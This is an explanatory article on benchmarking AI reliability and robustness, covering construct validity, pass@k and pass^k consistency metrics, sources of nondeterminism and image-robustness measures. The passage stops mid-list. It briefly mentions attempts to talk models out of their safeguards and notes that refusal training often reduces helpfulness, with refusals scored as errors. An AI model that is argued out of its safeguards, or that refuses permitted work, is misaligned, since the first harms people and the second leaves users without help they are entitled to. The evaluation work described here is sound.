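# Measuring the robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems with benchmarks

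## How a benchmark turns behaviour into a score, and why trust is harder to score than skill

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors used a groove in a surface as a reference point for measuring height. Developers use AI benchmarks to compare models, follow progress and promote new releases. Regulators have also begun to rely on them, and the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its provisions on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

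Many benchmarks measure a skill, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. Others try to measure trustworthiness, which covers the properties that justify relying on a system, including reliability, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. In both cases, the score results from a series of choices, and changing almost any of them can change the score.

### One item, from question to leaderboard

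*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, to show how a benchmark is put together. GSM8K is made up of school word problems like this one: a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at £3 a loaf; how much does she take in the day? The answer is 108. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, which someone had to judge a fair stand-in for reasoning, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

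Benchmark makers also choose which problems to include, and these are a small sample of all the problems they could have used. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that the makers used whatever items were easy to get. Exam questions are a typical example. If an exam bars calculators, its questions will use numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model copes with awkward ones.

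The evaluator then sends the model a prompt, which may contain only the question, add worked examples, or require the answer in a set format. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends using the same prompt for every model in a like-for-like comparison, but looking for the prompt that best suits a model when the aim is to find the most it can do. Evaluators must tune prompts on different items from those that produce the final score, and the guide lists failing to do so among the most common and most damaging mistakes.

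The model then answers under settings that the evaluator also controls. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, and reasoning effort controls how long the model works before it replies. Even at temperature zero the output can vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Providers may also compress a model or limit it to shorter inputs, so two evaluators who report testing the same model may have tested different versions of it.

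Suppose the reply is "She takes £108.00 over the day." A scorer turns this answer into a mark. The scorer can be an answer key, a program, a human or another model acting as judge. A crude exact-match rule would fail this reply because the text is not "108", so the mark would reflect formatting rather than arithmetic. Exact matching is still the most common method. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of benchmarks, compared with 17.1% that used a model as judge and 13.0% that used human ratings (some benchmarks use several methods). Model judges can handle free text but also make errors, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check them against human marks on a representative sample.

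If the evaluator runs an item five times and the model gets it right four times, the evaluator still has to combine the results into a single score. The same five answers score 0.8 if the evaluator takes the mean, 1 under a majority vote or a rule requiring at least one success, and 0 under a rule requiring five successes.

The headline score is the average over all items. With 200 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%. A rival at 83% may not be better, although comparing the two models item by item can give a more precise estimate of the difference. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria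 of good practice and likewise found that most did not report statistical significance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical method for grouped data, to the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

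A leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores and usually leaves out the intervals around those averages. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted the comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is the model plus everything used with it, including standing instructions, tools, memory, filters and the software that connects them. In an AI agent, this software is called the scaffold, and it runs the model in a loop so that the model can call tools and use the results to choose the next step. In a test, the corresponding layer is called the harness, which consists of the software, prompts, tools and settings the evaluator uses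 to run the model.

A benchmark score therefore describes a model in a particular harness. If the model is given a calculator, the baker's problem tests something else. The harness matters even more for trust, because much of what makes a product safe or dangerous is outside the model. A filter can stop a harmful request that the model would have answered, and access to a payment tool can turn a wrong answer into a wrong transfer. A company that chooses a model for its scores, then adds its own instructions and tools, has built a system that the benchmarks did not test. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the AI Act also treats systems and models separately, with requirements on accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems and other provisions for classifying general-purpose models.

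### Trustworthiness, reliability, robustness

The most widely quoted definitions come from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A payroll assistant is reliable if it handles the usual forms correctly every month, and robust if it also copes with a form photographed at an angle.

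AI research uses "robustness" and "reliability" a little differently. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or because an adversary changed them. Reliability tends to be the broader term, covering robustness as well as consistent and predictable behaviour in use.

Official lists disagree about what trustworthiness includes. NIST names seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The European Commission's expert group on AI settled on seven requirements in 2019. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) describes each requirement, along with the duties in the AI Act. Researchers who build benchmarks often work with shorter lists. For example, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal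 Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses five aspects to test models that handle both text and images.

| List | How it divides the subject | Where resistance to attack belongs |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Human control over decisions; technical robustness and safety; privacy and the handling of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and accessibility; the good of society and the environment; accountability | Robustness and safety |
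| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, beside duties on risk, documentation and transparency | Cybersecurity |
| NIST framework (2023) | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, with harmful bias kept in check | Mainly security and resilience |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | Separate definitions of terms, including accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety | Closest to resilience |
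| Zhang and colleagues | Truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy | Robustness; attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards count under safety |

The right-hand column matters when reading scores because two benchmarks can both use the word "robustness" while only one includes deliberate attacks, and a respectable list can support either usage. Some properties in one list also have no counterpart in another. For example, the EU group includes environmental well-being, which is not among NIST's seven properties.

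Politics also shapes the lists. According to the notice that now heads NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment on 9 December, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", in which SI stands for super intelligence.

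### Why trust has no answer key

The baker's 108 is correct no matter who asks or why. The statement "this assistant can be trusted with refunds" has no such answer key, because it covers behaviour across a great many conditions, some of which nobody has tried. Customers may misspell things, change their minds, lie or write in another language. The statement also applies only to refunds. The same assistant might be unfit to give advice on medicines, where errors do more harm.

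A little notation makes the gap plain. If sᵢ is the mark on item i, a skill score over n items is simply

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

The average cost per request of relying on a system is closer to

expected cost = Σ p(c) × f(c) × L(c),

where the sum runs over all conditions c that occur in use, p(c) is the share of requests that arrive under condition c, f(c) is the chance that the system fails there, and L(c) is what a failure costs. Testing can estimate f(c), for the conditions that the testers thought of. The other two quantities depend on who uses the system and for what, and no benchmark maker can know them for every buyer.

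Two assistants can have the same accuracy even when one's mistakes cost far more. If each mishandles 5 refund requests in 100, both score 95%. One might misspell five names, which cost £2 each to correct, for a total of £10. The other might misspell four names and send £5,000 to the wrong account, for a total of £5,008.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without failing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. In a service with a million requests a month, that still allows for up to about 3,000 failures a month. The bound holds only if real requests resemble the tested ones.

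Some of the properties on the official lists are hard to score for another reason. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, explains that many aspects of accuracy and performance have universally agreed metrics, while qualities such as explainability entered the field more recently and lack accepted measures. These qualities also depend on the person using the system. One clinician may accept an explanation of a diagnosis that another rejects, and better measurement would not settle the disagreement, since both may be right about what they need.

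Improving one property can also worsen another. Zhang and colleagues tried eight existing methods for making models more trustworthy and found that none improved every aspect of trustworthiness. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, often made it less helpful. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement for much the same reason, and in a draft on AI measurement it doubted that any single metric could meaningfully measure all of AI. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes a more recent NIST draft method that organisations can use to build assessments around their own objectives. Such tests fit their intended use better but are harder to compare.

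### Construct validity and rank correlation

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues define it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. Kearns remarks that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

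Evidence of validity takes several forms. Content validity means that the items cover all the important parts of the property, and predictive validity means that the score forecasts later performance. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less with tests of something else. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures depend on expert readings, and agreement between reviewers on a sample of 46 papers was moderate (kappa of 0.524), so the general picture is more reliable than the exact percentages.

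Assessing convergent and discriminant validity requires a measure of how far two benchmarks agree. Their raw scores are often on different scales, so researchers commonly compare how they rank the same systems. Rank correlation expresses this agreement as a number from +1 (identical order) to −1 (reversed order), with 0 meaning no overall tendency either way. The following example compares five invented systems on a mathematics benchmark and a robustness benchmark, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks.

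| System | Maths score | Maths rank | Robustness score | Robustness rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 71 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 81 | 3 | 52 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 74 | 4 | 64 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 58 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's formula for n systems without ties is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The two benchmarks agree moderately, with system C as the main exception.

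Chance alone would produce a coefficient of at least 0.6 about 18% of the time, because 21 of the 120 possible orders of five systems match the maths ranking at least that well. The coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. System C's robustness score could drop from 52 to 5 without changing ρ, even though that drop would matter to anyone about to deploy C.

The robustness benchmark should agree more closely with other robustness benchmarks than with the mathematics one. A ρ near 1 with the mathematics benchmark would mean that the two rank systems almost identically. This could be because more capable systems really are more robust, or because the robustness benchmark is just another test of ability, and the coefficient alone cannot show which. Eriksson and colleagues point to evidence that AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities, which has led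 critics to speak of "safetywashing", where gains in skill are presented as gains in safety.

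## Consistency: whether a system succeeds every time

Consistency is whether a system reaches the same outcome each time it runs the same task. One run per task cannot measure it. If an assistant mishandles 10 out of 100 refund requests, it may get those 10 wrong every time, or it may usually get them right. Telling the two apart requires running each task several times and having a rule for combining the results.

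### Counting successes over repeated tries

Suppose a system solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The chance that all k tries succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ.

With one try, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, the task's success rate. With more tries, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For example, a task with p = 0.8 has a pass@4 of 0.998 and a pass^4 of 0.41. To get the benchmark's score, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because the average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks.

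Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run a task n times and count c successes. Substituting c/n for p in the formula for pass^k gives an estimate that is too high on average. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced pass^k, avoids this by counting combinations. It estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.33. Substituting 5/6 for p instead gives (5/6)⁴, or 0.48.

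Both measures depend on ability as well as consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use an indicator meant to isolate consistency:

outcome consistency = the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either 1 or 0, which is p(1 − p) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the system always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the system has a 50% chance of solving it. A system that fails every task therefore scores 1, so the score means little without the system's accuracy. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, a system that has a 50% chance of solving each task scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

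### Two systems with the same accuracy

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, system A might always solve the same 90 and never solve the other 10, while system B solves each task on 90% of its attempts.

| Indicator | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@4 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| pass^4 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

B is the better choice when someone can check the answers and trying again takes little time or money, because retrying improves B's results but not A's. A programmer with good automatic tests can run B until the code passes, and four tries will almost always be enough. Even without a checker, taking the majority answer of three runs raises B's success rate to at least 97% if its errors are independent.

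A is better for unattended work, as long as its operator can find out which ten tasks it fails. The operator can then give those tasks to a person and leave the rest to A. B's tasks can't be divided this way, and a task that B performs every day will go wrong about three times a month. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that 90% success with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant, whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable for an agent that acts alone.

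Which ten tasks A fails also matters. If they are the only ones written in Welsh, A never helps customers who write in Welsh, while B helps them as well as it helps anyone else.

### Where pass^k comes from

Researchers used pass@k for code generation, where unit tests can identify a working program among several attempts. Yao and colleagues at Sierra proposed pass^k in June 2024 for jobs such as customer service, where each customer expects the first attempt to work. Their benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records through software tools, and must follow a written company policy. The scorer compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

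The best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. If it had always solved the same 61% of tasks, its pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o was between these extremes, solving some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes.

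Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer phrased things differently in each run. This is closer to real service, but it means pass^8 also reflects how well the agent coped with different conversations. Faulty tasks can also lower pass^k, even when the agent behaves perfectly consistently. A wrong answer key can make it look as if the agent never solves a task. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

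Researchers still use pass^k, although the models it was first used to measure have been superseded. *CAST* (2026), on training agents to use tools over long tasks, measures success with pass^k on τ-bench and on an extension with more varied customers. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected retail and airline tasks and divides pass^3 by single-try accuracy to separate consistency from skill. With four tries instead of three, that ratio would be 1 for system A above and 0.73 for system B.

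### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), which tests consistency on much easier tasks. It put 544 short prompts to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

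The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that test the same ability with different names, wording or layout, and the correct answer may change from one variant to the next. To build the families, Kelly and colleagues:

- collected elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and used them to draw up a list of basic abilities;
- wrote new seed prompts, each testing one ability, and kept those that were simple, relatable and likely to shock people if a leading model failed;
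- required at least one wrong answer from a panel of five models, with four tries each;
- wrote variants, each of which also had to defeat at least one model on a panel enlarged to seven;
- gave each seed to four people and dropped the family if fewer than three solved it;
- removed 115 of the remaining 251 families after checking for ambiguity, wrong answers and other faults.

They then ran each prompt six times on every model. If a model answers prompt j correctly cⱼ times, the main score for the family is

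family pass^4 = the product over the four prompts of C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4).

This strict score estimates the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, are all correct, and the published figure is the average over all 136 families. A family with all 24 answers correct scores 1. One wrong answer lowers the score to 1/3, a second on the same prompt to 1/15, and a third on that prompt to 0. The matching lenient score, family pass@4, is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs is correct.

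The table gives results for six of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
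| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4% (±4.3 points). Every model scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

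Much of that gap comes from the strict rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on family pass^4, because one error in 16 runs fails the whole family. Refusals also count as errors. Counting them and other missing answers as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

A model gets full credit for ability on a family if it reliably solves one of the four prompts, even if it never solves the other three. Kelly and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability because they solve nearly every family at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it fails nearly the same prompts every time. It behaves like system A, and most of its gap comes from about a dozen prompts it cannot do. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the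 shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts with mixed results.

More reasoning can make mixed results consistent. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was still 97.9%, but its pass^4 was only 90.7% and its family pass^4 was 74.3%. A company that chooses low effort to save money is therefore unlikely to get the published figure.

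Extra effort helped far less with images. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. This is partly because 58% of the prompts include an image, but the models were also weaker with images. The top nine scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on families with images. The 73% is approximate because Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, to label the errors, although a second model's labels gave 72%.

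### How the choice of prompts affects the gap

At least one model had already failed each prompt in the exam, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The first panel made 20 attempts at each seed, and a seed needed at least one failure to pass the filter. If each attempt succeeded independently 95% of the time, the seed would have a 64% chance of passing. At 99.9% success, the chance would be only 2%. The filter therefore removed most of the questions that models almost never get wrong, which are common in everyday use. If nine equally ordinary families that all models always solve were added for each family in the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra would score 99.2% instead of 92.4%, and the widest gap would shrink from 80 points to about 8.

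Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the filtering and offer two reassurances. First, none of the 18 tested models was on the panel, and 16 came out after prompt collection ended, so the filter did not simply pick out the tested models' own unlucky runs. This also supports the finding that new models still have blind spots that older ones had. Second, models do about equally well on seeds and variants, but this is weak evidence because variants had to pass the same kind of filter.

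The filter may also have affected the ranking. The panel had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam is harder for Google and Anthropic models, which would partly explain why OpenAI has three of the top four places.

A few doubtful items can make a difference among the highest-scoring models. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but few failed the other three prompts. The variant had passed a manual check, so the failures may reflect a weakness the models share, but an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern. One wrong key lowers an otherwise perfect model's score by 0.7 points.

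There is also no human score to compare with 92.4%, because nobody has tested whether a person could get 16 out of 16. People attempted only the seed prompts, once each and without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds that were kept. Twelve of the 18 models had a higher single-try accuracy over the full set.

The format is also narrow, since each prompt is a single question with no tools, standing instructions or conversation. This keeps the result from depending on an agent's software, but it leaves out most of what an assistant does in a long task. In a long task, one miscounted item can spoil everything that follows, or the assistant may notice the mistake and correct it.

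### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random using these probabilities. Kelly and colleagues kept each provider's default settings, so their runs included this randomness.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent task five times and found low outcome consistency, even though they used temperature zero wherever the models allowed it. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make every run identical.

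Rounding is part of the reason a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum can differ in its last binary digits depending on the order. A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

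The order changes because providers process several customers' requests in one batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the routines on graphics chips divide up their sums according to the size of the batch, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers depending on what else arrives at that moment. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing server load as the main reason nearly all such services give varying results. The effect also occurs on ordinary processors.

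Most of these differences are harmless because the most likely token stays the same. But when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can swap their order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the rest of the text can then diverge, since each new token depends on those before it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluation set-ups and model judges often rely on temperature zero being repeatable, so both the scorer and the system under test may vary between runs.

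Agents have further sources of variation, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort by layer:

| Layer | What can change between runs | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of token | The random draw | Fix the random seed and the settings |
| Model service | Batch size, rounding, model version | Run the model on one's own machines; a seed usually does not help |
| Context | Retrieved documents, memory, available tools | Save the exact input and reuse it |
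| Control software | Retries, time limits, fallback steps | Fix the software version and the timing |
| Tools and surroundings | Web pages, databases, the user's replies | Use recorded responses |

A small difference in an early layer can grow. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent that receives the same customer message in several runs. It might ask a question in one run, check the account in another and pass the case to a person in a third.

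How much to hold fixed between runs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Recorded tool responses isolate the model, while live tools better show what customers will experience. Timing also matters because the formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume independent runs with an unchanging p. Five runs on one afternoon may share the same server conditions and model version, and they cannot reveal a change the provider makes a month later.

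Removing all this variation would not make a system reliable. A fully deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same input, so its outcome consistency is 1 even if that answer is wrong. It may also fail when the question changes slightly. For each of the top 12 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, between 61% and 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three in all six runs.

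## Robustness: how far performance falls when conditions change

A system that answers a question correctly every time may still fail when the wording changes, a tool breaks down or someone tries to deceive it. Robustness tests compare the system's performance before and after such a change. The result holds only for the kind of change the evaluator made. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

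Robustness tests fall into three main groups:

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What the evaluator computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Where the inputs come from, such as a new set of photographs | The task and the possible answers | Accuracy on the new inputs, compared with what ordinary accuracy predicts |
| Harmless change | Wording, data format, image quality or the behaviour of tools | The meaning of the task and the correct result | Ratio of changed to baseline accuracy; share of answers that flip |
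| Deliberate attack | Whatever the attacker chooses, in order to cause a failure | The attacker's goal and any limits on access, effort or size of change | Worst-case accuracy, or the share of attacks that succeed |

The evaluator also has to keep the model, harness and scorer the same.

### The ratio of changed to baseline accuracy

The simplest indicator divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it. Rabanser and colleagues use this version for agents:

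robustness ratio = min(accuracy after the change / baseline accuracy, 1).

An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks as written and 72 after rewording scores 0.90 (72/80). The cap at 1 prevents a lucky improvement from counting as extra robustness, but it also biases scores slightly downward. Even when a change has no real effect, chance will raise accuracy in some tests and lower it in others. The cap removes only the gains, so the average comes out slightly below 1.

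A bigger problem appears when two systems start from different baselines.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy after the change | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Robustness ratio | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Failures per 100 tasks, before and after | 10, then 19 | 50, then 52 |

System Q has the better ratio but fails more often than P under both conditions, so P is the better choice for anyone who just needs the tasks done. The ratio is still useful, because P's failures nearly double in the new conditions and its ordinary score is a poor guide to how it will do there. Publishing both accuracies next to the ratio lets readers see this. With the ratio alone, a system that guesses at random looks perfectly robust, because no change makes its guesses worse.

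### ImageNet-C and damaged photographs

Computer vision researchers faced this problem years before anyone tested agents. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by digitally damaging the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity.

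Some kinds of damage make pictures much harder to recognise than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error for damage type c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s and both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7.

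This looks like a large gain in robustness, but ResNet-50 was also better on undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A second indicator, relative mCE, therefore subtracts each network's ordinary error rate before dividing. If fog raised the error rate to 80% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50 (invented figures), the corruption error would be 61/80, or 76%, and the relative version would be (61 − 23.9) / (80 − 43.5), or 102%. ResNet-50 would recognise more of the foggy pictures, but fog would add slightly more to its error rate than to AlexNet's. In the real results, mCE also improved between AlexNet and ResNet, while relative mCE suggested a slight decline in robustness.

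### Effective robustness under natural shift

Natural shift tests use unmodified inputs from a new source. ImageNetV2, for example, is an attempt to reproduce the original ImageNet test with new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets. Most ImageNet models of the time scored about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

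Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Among models with no special robustness training, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore gave a model credit only for beating the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

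where β is the accuracy under shift that the trend predicts. To find the trend, they converted each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), and fitted a straight line. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where each further point represents a larger proportional change in successes or failures.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the idea with one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The predictions below use an invented trend line, logit(β) = logit(x) − 0.55. On this line, a model with 75% ordinary accuracy loses about 12 points.

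| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 69.8% | +5.2 points |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 83.9% | −7.9 points |

The first model is more robust in this sense, although the second still gets one more photograph in every hundred right.

Most techniques that were supposed to make models robust gave no benefit on the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues tested. Robustness to computer-made damage or attacks often carried over weakly or not at all, so a good ImageNet-C score was poor evidence that a model would handle new photographs well. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and even then the best models beat the ImageNetV2 trend by only one or two points. More data of the same kind raises accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but it moves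 the model along the trend line rather than above it.

Effective robustness can also improve while accuracy under shift falls. On a test with nearly identical video frames, models trained to resist attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend. But for ResNet-50 models, that training lowered accuracy under the shift by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy under shift with the special training minus accuracy without it. A useful technique has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

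The choice of "ordinary" test also affects how robust a model appears. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, another photograph collection. ImageNet differs from the data a YFCC model was trained on. If the model scores low on ImageNet, the trend predicts a low score on ImageNetV2 as well, and that prediction is easier to beat.

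### Answers that flip in both directions

Even when the average stays exactly the same, many individual answers may have changed. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks as written and 80 after rewording, but 12 of its earlier successes are now failures and 12 of its earlier failures are now successes. The robustness ratio is 1. The flip rate shows the difference:

flip rate = (successes lost + successes gained) / number of tasks.

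Here it is 24%. The 12 gains elsewhere are of little help to a company that had checked the 12 lost tasks and relied on them.

Some answers would have flipped without any rewording, because many systems give inconsistent results on repeated runs. If a system has a 90% chance of solving each task, two runs with identical instructions will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to run the original wording at least twice to get a baseline. If 24% of answers flip after rewording and the baseline is 18%, this suggests that the rewording caused only a modest part of the instability.

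Hendrycks and Dietterich used a related indicator for images. Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or getting brighter. For most of these sequences, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs that receive different labels. It counts any change of label, whether or not either label is right, so a network that gives every picture the same label has a perfect score. Flip rates, like ratios, should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

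### Reworded instructions and failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues applied the robustness ratio to agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an audit, and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They made three kinds of change:

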